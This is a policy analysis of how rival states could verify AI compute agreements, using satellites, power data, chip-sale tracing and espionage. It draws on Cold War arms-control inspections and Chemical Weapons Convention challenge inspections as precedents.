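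*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) distinguishes technologies that ease the trade-off from those that worsen it. Better satellites raise the chance of detection without adding to what a treaty exposes. Better concealment worsens the trade-off because the rival then needs more intrusive monitoring to be equally sure. Inspection equipment helps if it collects only what the agreement requires and the host can confirm this. But the rival may have to reveal how its equipment works to convince the host, which it may not want to do.

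The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used this kind of equipment. The United States had proposed inspections almost anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them at its own factories. Its negotiators settled for less access and a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

At an AI site, a device might report only whether the chips' total work had exceeded the declared amount. This would reveal much less than a log of every job, and could detect a violation just as well if the device covered all the chips. Halving the loss from each step at the classified site, from 10 units to 5, would make a deal possible again. Information barriers apply the same idea to nuclear warheads. Daley calls it conjecture whether such a system could withstand a state adversary, although researchers have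 reduced the information revealed in six narrow verification tasks. Frequent reports would also reveal more than a single one, because a daily yes or no could show when a project was busy.

No device can protect a secret that is itself the subject of the agreement. Vaynman gives the example of a rule against placing a weapon at military bases. A state cannot show that it is complying without revealing where the bases are. Similarly, a government that classifies the existence of an AI site, or its number of chips, would have to reveal that secret before inspectors could install any device.

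Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could do the monitoring and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust that body to report violations and keep out spies. The Iraqi case shows why a host might not trust it.

### If one side expects a decisive lead

Some governments may believe that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI system would gain a lasting advantage. They would then expect a very large gain from cheating. If that gain were 70 units and the loss from being caught were 60, even certain detection would not deter them.

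The original model gives more reason for hope. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring gives away no other secrets, a deal is possible however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would know about a violation at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so the cheater would gain nothing from having signed. The simplified version leaves this out because it treats the gain from cheating as fixed, while early detection would reduce it.

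But the proof relies on assumptions that AI may not satisfy. It assumes that rounds are short and that a state has only a small chance of completing its weapon in any one of them. At the invented site, where a run at the threshold takes 29 days, even continuous monitoring might leave the rival only a few weeks to act. The leading state also needs compensation for holding back. In the model, its rival offers a better settlement of their disputes and keeps to it because the leader could otherwise start arming again. A government that expected to dominate the world would ask for a great deal, and its threat to resume arming would be weaker once the rival had caught up.

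Daley therefore limits his proposal to cases where neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that was behind would welcome early warning of its rival's progress, but a leading state confident of a decisive advantage would have no reason to provide it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to some deal before the details of enforcement matter.

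Hostile states can still agree to inspection. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that rivals who expect each other to cheat become more willing to risk a closely monitored deal when political upheaval makes them less sure of each other's intentions. Uncertainty about who is ahead in AI might have a similar effect, since a government that could be losing has reason to want a warning. Classification would add to that uncertainty, so it could make an agreement more attractive to both sides while making compliance harder to check.

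## What can a rival learn without being let in?

If the government that runs the invented site with 100,000 chips turns inspectors away, its rival still has satellites, trade records, intercepted messages and spies. These would probably show that the site exists and roughly how much computing it can do, but probably not whether it has trained a model above the agreed 10^26 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run as separate violations. Most of what a state can observe from outside concerns data centres.

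### Buildings, cooling and heat

An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a site that draws 150 megawatts has to get rid of about 150 megawatts of heat, usually through rows of chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which presents a public database of large sites, names this equipment as a key reason outsiders can find the sites. The buildings are less distinctive. Epoch AI measures the main ones at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, at 0.07 square kilometres, or about ten football pitches, and plenty of warehouses are as big.

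Analysts can also follow a site's construction in successive pictures, as workers clear the ground, put up the buildings and install the cooling, so a rival may have months of warning before the first chip runs. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that infrared images show when a data centre starts operating, because its chillers and substations begin to give off heat. SatVu sells such images, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

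Classification does little to hide any of this. A government can fence the site and classify its purpose, but satellites can still photograph it. Anyone can find the US National Security Agency's large data centre in Utah on a satellite map, but the map doesn't show what its computers do.

Estimating the number of chips is harder than finding the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, shows what outsiders can estimate when they know who owns a site. It puts the power of the site's computers at 237 megawatts and its chips at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that those at the invented site resemble. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and information on which chips were available and how efficient they were. They work out to 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At other large sites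 on Epoch AI's list, the ratio ranges from about 0.8 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.3 at Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, because some chips do more work than others with the same power.

Suppose the rival estimates that 120 of the invented site's 150 megawatts reach the computers and the rest goes to cooling and losses. If it does not know what kind of chips are inside, those ratios imply anywhere from 95,000 to 148,000 H100-equivalents. The 120-megawatt estimate may also be wrong. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers cautioned that capacity estimates based on cooling can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. If the true power could be half or double the estimate, the range widens to about 47,000 to 297,000.

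A run at the threshold would take two months at the bottom of this range and ten days at the top. The rival would therefore know that the site could break the agreement, but not whether it had.

### Electricity

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of FLOP a site performs from its energy use, and compare this to the way economists have used electricity consumption to question China's reported growth. The rival might get the energy figures by spying on the grid operator or by measuring activity on the grid itself.

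In the example, a run at the threshold takes 150 megawatts for 29 days, or about 104 gigawatt-hours. A site with similar chips that averaged less than 12 megawatts over a year could not have completed one in that year, so good energy data can rule out such a run at a small site. The data cannot prove that one took place at a large site, because ten permitted runs of 10^25 FLOP, or several weeks of inference at full load, would use about as much energy as one run of 10^26.

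The pattern of power use might help a rival distinguish training from inference, because a training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, while inference for users rises and falls with demand. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its power consumption if a state was trying to mislead the observer. They were considering measurements taken at the data centre, and a rival watching from outside would have much coarser ones.

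A government could keep the site out of the grid's records by generating its own power, but a power plant is also hard to hide. xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains that Epoch AI estimates capacity from turbine permits, land-use maps and pictures of cooling equipment.

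### Chips and equipment

Chips leave a trail of orders, payments and shipments before they reach any site. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It located the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15% of the world total, although it was looking only for large sites that public sources could confirm. So a rival might learn that a defence contractor had bought 100,000 chips long before it learned where they had gone.

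Customs and bank records could also show that a country was importing more chips than its declared sites needed, though smuggling makes these records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the gap between those figures is thirteen times the capacity of the invented site. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report summarised in BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, but they can do this only with shipments they can reach.

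A count of the chips inside a country also leaves out those it rents abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, through a cloud service. A satellite picture of the building would not have shown who was using it, though a government would be less likely to put a classified project on rented foreign machines.

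A state that classifies its chip purchases can keep the buyer's name and the delivery address out of public records. Hiding chip manufacturing is much harder, and *How to Catch a GPU* describes covert factories for frontier AI chips as infeasible today because they are so large and complex. If the chips come from another country, that country's companies know at least the first buyer. If the state makes its own, the rival has to start from an estimate of the factories' output.

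### Communications and computer networks

To find out what the chips are doing, the rival needs information from the project's staff or computers. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies collect more intelligence on China's regulators, on the executives, lead researchers and computer systems of its AI laboratories, and on the laboratories' IT suppliers. Intercepted messages about deadlines or failed runs might show that a large run was under way, and access to the site's computers could reveal the run's exact size. Espionage could therefore, in principle, show whether a run exceeded the threshold, which satellites, power data and sales records cannot.

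Classification also obstructs this kind of collection the most. Researchers at a company may discuss their work by email and store it with a cloud provider. A classified site would probably have an air gap, with no connection between its computers and outside networks, and staff would discuss the work only on secure systems. Spies could still get in through the equipment, software and people that enter the building, but the rival could not count on success, so if it found nothing, it could not tell whether there was anything to find.

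Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six layers that might each verify an agreement, with satellite pictures and open sources only as supplements. But they say that the effectiveness of national intelligence is unclear and that third parties would find it hard to check. A rival that used stolen logs to accuse the government would have to expose its source or ask other states to take its word.

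*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. Human sources may matter most at an air-gapped site, whether the rival recruits them or they come forward as whistleblowers.

### What secrecy takes away

Much of what outsiders know about data centres comes from paperwork. Bloomberg found that Chinese companies planned to equip 39 new data centres with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from export to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had authorised the construction. A government could keep such approvals secret for a classified project, along with research papers, job advertisements and the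 contractor's financial filings. A site that serves no outside customers also produces no cloud records.

The government would find it much harder to hide the construction work, the power supply, the heat, and the site's need for chips that only a few factories make. With only this evidence, a rival could still find the invented site, but it would estimate the site's capacity less accurately. Epoch AI says that satellite images combined with permits and hardware specifications let it estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Without the permits and specifications, the rival would be left with the factor-of-two uncertainty in the cooling estimate and would have to guess the type of chip. That guess matters more each year. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 Google's Omaha site will need only 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the invented site's 120 megawatts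 could run about 275,000 H100-equivalents.

Even without formal secrecy, outsiders often cannot tell who uses a site or for what. Epoch AI's page on the Omaha site names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found that estimates of China's total compute varied widely, so it urged the American government to seek information from cloud companies. It said the government probably could not otherwise know how China was using its chips.

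### How large a cluster could stay hidden?

Published estimates differ mainly in what they assume about the state doing the hiding. The table's last column adds the time a cluster of each size would need for the example run, if it used the same chips.

| Chips in the cluster | Could a state hide it? | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult, but *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule it out | 29 days |
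| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it; possible with active concealment (*How to Catch a GPU*) | About 9 months |
| 5,000 | Probably yes (Scher and Thiergart) | About 19 months |
| 1,000 | Likely, since its cooling resembles that of ordinary buildings (*How to Catch a GPU*) | Almost 8 years |

*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the figure of 10,000 chips, or about 10 megawatts, rests on a single analysis by an outside researcher. Intelligence agencies may do better. Below 10 megawatts, the number of candidates also grows quickly. The same survey cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. These counts exclude the millions of other buildings that draw as much power as a small data centre.

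*How to Catch a GPU* also uses sales records to estimate a limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to an owning company. The paper assumes that further work could trace most of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for, so no hidden cluster could be much larger than that. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips could complete the run in three days. But a site of that size would be among the largest in the world and very hard to hide from satellites.

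A state could instead divide the training among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart consider twenty sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 megawatts, that together train one model. They suggest that a government determined to cheat could easily afford this if it cost, say, 30% more than using a single site. But the state would have to hide all twenty. If a rival had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The chances may well not be independent, since a method of concealment that worked at one site would probably work at the others. Finding one small cluster also would not prove that it belonged to a larger run.

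In the most optimistic published estimate, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under a deal it proposes (reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). This assumes that chip companies provide customer records and that each side audits the other, so a rival with only national technical means should expect to do worse. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

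Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so the missing 1.5% would be 30,000, enough to complete the run in the example in a little over three months. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power, so the same percentage there would be 300,000, enough to complete the run in ten days.

The AI Futures Project is less worried because it asks instead how long a hidden project of this relative size would need to reach a decisive military advantage. It estimates more than a decade, which is plausible if the leaders keep growing. Epoch AI wrote that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-class chips within two years if trends held, and a state would struggle to hide anything on that scale. A secret project would then probably stay well behind the frontier but still break a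 fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP.

### Which rules could a rival check from outside?

National technical means work best for agreements about large physical things. A ban on building new sites is the easiest to verify, since a rival can compare pictures from different dates and does not need to know exactly how big a site is. A rival could also verify an agreement to shut a large site down completely, because the site would stop giving off heat.

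A cap on the size of sites is possible but needs a wide margin. The invented site would exceed a cap of 100 megawatts by half, but a rival that relied on the cooling equipment could be sure of a violation only at a much larger site, such as one of 1,000 megawatts. A limit on chip production would fall somewhere in between. Satellites can show a government building or expanding a chip factory, but a rival would have to estimate how many AI chips leave it.

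The rival could only partly check the hypothetical agreement on declaring training runs in this way. It could look for large sites missing from the declarations and rule out sites that used too little power for a run that had to be declared. But it would depend on espionage to detect an undeclared run at any large site it had found.

Breaking a rule about what a model is trained on, how it is tested for safety or how it is used leaves almost no physical trace. A site that trains on forbidden data about viruses gives off the same heat as one that trains on novels. Foreign governments can test a released model, but not a classified one. A spy might discover a violation by luck, but no amount of spying from outside would let a compliant government prove that it was following the rules.

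A rival without inspectors is therefore restricted to blunt agreements, such as a cap on data centres, which would limit medical research and commercial services as much as secret training. The Institute for Progress warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

Even a blunt cap would need frequent revision. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a government could match the hypothetical site's computing with about 60 megawatts in two years and 14 megawatts in five. The latter is close to the size below which satellites can't reliably detect a site.

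## Why did the Cold War powers add inspectors to satellites?

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were each like the rival outside the hypothetical AI site. From 1972 they limited weapons that each side could count by satellite, and they did not begin admitting each other's inspectors to missile bases and factories until 1988. They needed inspectors because the later treaties covered things satellites could not see. The change also required a Soviet leader willing to open his bases, and the Americans themselves kept it from going further.

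### Three inspections or seven

The United States had called for inspectors since 1946, when its Baruch Plan proposed letting an international body inspect all atomic energy facilities without limit. Soviet leaders rejected the plan. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* quotes their UN delegate, Jacob Malik, who argued in 1948 that other countries could learn everything they wanted to know and then find a pretext to drop disarmament.

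When the two sides negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, the dispute turned to how many inspections to allow. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections, against an American proposal for 20. It withdrew the offer the following year, saying that the West wanted only to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, but the Soviet government would still accept only two or three.

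Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to American diplomatic records. Khrushchev mainly doubted that inspectors would limit themselves to inspecting, however many inspections there were. When the diplomat Averell Harriman argued for inspectors, Khrushchev compared him to a cat that promised to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon alone. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty they signed in August 1963, which removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

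### Treaties designed for satellites

During the 1960s satellites became good enough to count missile silos. President Johnson told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on national technical means, which probably helped bring Moscow to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), usually known as SALT I, stopped construction of new fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles and capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles to two small areas in each country.

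In both texts, each side promised to check the other by its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other side's means, and not to deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change how it already built or overhauled weapons. This exception worried the American delegation, which stated separately that it attached particular importance to the ban where submarines were fitting out or in their berths. The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could voice their suspicions.

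Satellites suited these agreements because a missile silo is large and stays in one place, but a missile on a truck can move between satellite passes or be hidden in a garage. The United States had wanted SALT I to ban mobile launchers for long-range missiles, but withdrew the proposal six days before the signing. It said it would regard the deployment of such launchers as inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

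Counting launchers also left out spare missiles in storage. Satellites could not detect how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, and by the 1970s some missiles carried ten. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says this is why the SALT treaties counted launchers instead of warheads. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, partly solved the problem by counting every missile of a given type as a multiple-warhead missile once a side had tested that type with several warheads.

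The size of underground tests caused a longer argument. A treaty of 1974 limited them to 150 kilotons, meaning the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT. Seismologists estimate the yield Y in kilotons from the magnitude m of the tremor, using a formula of the form

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y.

The value of a depends on geology. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, where the Americans had measured their own tests. Suppose the difference in a was 0.35 and b was 0.8, which are realistic values. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a permitted Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then estimate

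150 × 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 410 kilotons.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the US government was overestimating the yields.

### Inspectors at bases, factories and test sites

In 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries adopted the Stockholm Document. It let a state send four officers to inspect another's large military exercises, and the host had no right to refuse. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history published in 1993, records only five such inspections in 1987.

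The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents. In the first 60 days of inspections, from July 1988, teams of ten Americans could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and western Europe. The inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their length. Later visits confirmed that the host had destroyed its missiles and closed its sites, and up to 20 a year came at short notice in the first three years. The two sides had carried out 851 inspections by 2001, when the right to inspect ended.

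The inspectors stayed permanently at two factories. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia. That plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains. Satellite images could not reliably have shown which missile was leaving in a closed railcar. The Americans guarded the gates and patrolled the perimeter day and night, and took X-ray images of the missile canisters. Soviet officials objected to the imaging system until the two sides agreed on changes to the equipment and how the inspectors used it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*,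 a chapter of Harahan's history.

Hosting inspectors took nearly as much organisation as sending them. The Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency, which officials expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The agency sent American teams and escorted Soviet ones, and the FBI's director chose its first deputy director for counterintelligence.

The two countries also tried inspection to help settle their dispute about underground tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each brought instruments to the other's test site to measure a nuclear explosion, first in Nevada in August and then in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they could calculate the yield from its speed without having to account for the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer.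 The experiment also gave seismologists explosions of known size to check their formulas against. In 1990 the governments agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty entered into force, 16 years after they had signed it.

START, a treaty signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, brought inspectors to long-range missiles. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, and its inspection protocol, well over 100 pages long, provided for 12 types of inspection. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that individual missiles did not carry more.

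In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker, who was later the RAND paper's lead author, explains how New START simplified this system in 2010. It reduced the types of inspection to two and ended continuous monitoring at factories, which had reportedly been expensive and not very useful. Inspectors also began counting the warheads actually on a missile. They chose a missile at a base, and the hosts opened its front end but kept the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328.

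### Why both sides changed

The Cold War powers added inspectors largely because of what the later treaties covered. Verifying the elimination of a whole class of missiles required evidence about storage sites and factories, and verifying a limit on actual warheads required someone to look under the nose cone. But scope was also a political choice, since the negotiators in 1963 and 1972 had left out what they would have needed inspectors to check.

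In 2002 the United States and Russia limited warheads in another treaty, SORT, which had no verification rules of its own. START's inspections were still running and supplied some of the evidence about compliance. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify SORT once those inspections ended. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because its nuclear arsenal was expensive to maintain.

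Gorbachev's change of policy seems to have been decisive in 1987. In March the Americans proposed inspection at "any time and place" and were surprised when the Soviets accepted. In April Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state, George Shultz, stricter verification than Washington was prepared to accept. The same month he said publicly that inspectors should have access to factories, testing grounds and the missiles that remained after reductions, including those on combat duty. His motives were partly practical, as the declassified documents show that he wanted a quick INF agreement and then deep cuts in long-range weapons before Reagan left office.

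The American government now had to consider Soviet inspectors at its own factories. Its proposal had included challenge inspections on 24 hours' notice, and some hard-liners had supported them as a way to make Moscow reject the treaty. Time reported in 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected when it seemed Moscow might agree. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile factory "drove our people up the wall". That August, American negotiators proposed limiting challenge inspections to a few facilities.

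The official explanation was that Moscow had since agreed to scrap all its medium-range missiles worldwide, so there would be no factories or launch sites left to inspect. This has some merit, because under a complete ban a single missile proves a violation. Baker adds that a state would have to test-fly banned missiles to maintain or improve them, and the other side could detect the flights. But the explanation leaves out the security agencies' objections, and the plant at Votkinsk was still making missiles.

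Reciprocity made inspection acceptable because each side received the same access it gave. It also limited inspection to what the more reluctant side could tolerate at home, and in the summer of 1987 that side was the United States. The following year, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that START would probably need some form of challenge inspection. Baker found that, in practice, inspectors under INF, START and New START went only to declared facilities.

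Domestic politics also encouraged Washington to insist on inspectors. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Reagan had spent years calling earlier treaties unverifiable, so his own treaty needed inspections to look better. It also said that the public expected too much of inspections.

### Technical work before a treaty

Scientists worked on how to verify a complete test ban long before governments agreed on one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group spent two decades working out how countries could share seismic data quickly enough to detect tests, and tried out its methods in large international exercises from 1984. Diplomats who negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 could therefore start from a system the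 group had already tried out.

That treaty has never entered into force, but most of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are working. Daley takes the group's work as evidence that joint technical testing can precede political agreement. He warns that AI verification scientists could not take 20 years and would need short cycles they could revise as the technology changed.

### National or international inspectors

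The test-ban treaty gives its inspections to an international organisation, while the Americans and Soviets inspected each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks for such patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 5% of the time. Treaties with more members used such inspectors 47% of the time. International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

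All ten clauses in the database against interfering with national technical means came from two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. But the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the test-ban treaty have many members and also protect national technical means from interference, so this result may depend on which treaties the database includes or how the researchers classified them. An AI agreement with many members could therefore contain such a clause without being as novel as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. Their analysis came out of a two-day event, and its figures show what negotiators chose but don't measure which inspectors worked better.

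An agreement between two AI rivals would resemble the American and Soviet cases, in which each side trusted its own inspectors most. For a wider treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer an international inspectorate, partly because a government would find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. They would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use visits to follow up anything unusual.

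### What ended

Few of the American and Russian arrangements have survived. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspection rights had expired 18 years earlier, so the accusation relied on American intelligence.

New START inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 but stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He objected to opening Russian bases to a country that, he said, was helping Ukraine attack them. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready.

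### Secret programmes and AI

Inspectors entered missile bases that held classified weapons, and the hosts could let them count the weapons without revealing the designs. The hosts could not keep the bases themselves secret, because the treaties required both sides to declare them. Inspectors could enter the classified AI site in the example on similar terms if the government declared it, but if the government hid the site, the rival would still depend on satellites and spies to find it.

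In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon using secret facilities while international inspectors checked the ones it had declared. Governments later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more power to visit other places in countries that accept the new rules. According to Baker, the agency still finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services.

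Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each type of nuclear treaty. This record is encouraging but limited, because there were few known attempts at serious violations and undiscovered violations would not appear in it. The Arms Control Association also notes that a visit covers only one place at one time and can never prove that something does not exist elsewhere.

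Baker is fairly optimistic about AI verification. States have disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases, so they might disclose their data centres. The strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, which suggests starting with limited AI monitoring and extending it. But this optimism depends on engineers developing secure ways to check AI chips without exposing the work on them, whereas inspectors could verify missiles with simple counting and measurement.

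Inspectors would learn much less by counting at the invented site. If the rival used a full New START quota of 18 visits a year there, evenly spaced, an inspector would arrive about every 20 days. At least one visit would fall within a 29-day training run, but the inspector would find the same 100,000 chips whether or not the run was taking place. Guards at the gate, as at Votkinsk, could detect chips entering or leaving but could not tell what the chips had computed. The INF Treaty banned every missile in its class, so finding one was enough to prove a violation, but the chips also have legitimate uses.

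Destroying a missile also removes a weapon that would take time to replace, whereas removing chips leaves a state with any weights it has already copied. AI technology changes faster than missile technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. Recruiting inspectors would also be hard, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while some senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

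The strategic situation may differ even more. During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other, and some of their agreements depended on both accepting this vulnerability. Daley notes that a race for a lasting lead in AI may have no such balance.

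## How do inspectors enter a secret site under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

American and Soviet inspectors went only to places the host had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely and lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, would send the inspectors. No state seems ever to have used this right, so the evidence on how it would work comes from the treaty's text and practice inspections.

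### From request to report

Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the rights and duties of the states involved. Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives the timetable. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries applied these rules to an invented case. In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country of making chemical weapons at an undeclared industrial complex of about 50 buildings. The US evidence is a second-hand report from a doctor, an intercepted telephone call, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

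The United States delivers its request to the OPCW's director-general and the 41 states on the Executive Council at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The request must describe the suspected violation and the information behind it, but the treaty sets no standard of proof. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, which preserves some surprise.

The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31. The requesting and inspected states may not vote, so if they sit on the council, the inspection is harder to block. Tucker thinks the council is extremely unlikely to block an inspection.

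The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No inspector may be a national of either state, but the requesting state can name an observer to accompany the team. The host can turn the observer away, in which case the final report records the refusal. Once the team arrives, Part X sets these limits for an undeclared site:

| Latest time after arrival in the country | What has to happen |
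|---|---|
| 12 hours | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The host lets them inside |
| 192 hours | The inspection ends, 84 hours after it began, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Much of the delay is for negotiating the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line at least 10 metres outside the buildings it wants to inspect. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole original area. A host might want a larger area to keep the inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait, or to gain more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line becomes final.

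While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can also check departing vehicles, though the host may limit what they see inside. They may not search people, incoming vehicles or private cars. During one practice inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors focused on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. These rules would make it hard to remove a tanker of nerve agent, but an employee could drive out with incriminating papers.

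In the workshop's case, the inspectors reach the site after 33 hours, and the host keeps them outside until 108 hours have passed. The treaty requires access "as soon as possible", but according to Tucker the US Department of Defense regarded the full period as an absolute right, which others disputed. The rules for declared sites are stricter. Inspectors must reach most of them within 24 hours and get in after a briefing of no more than three hours. A state that has hidden a site can therefore keep inspectors out for about three days longer than one that has declared it.

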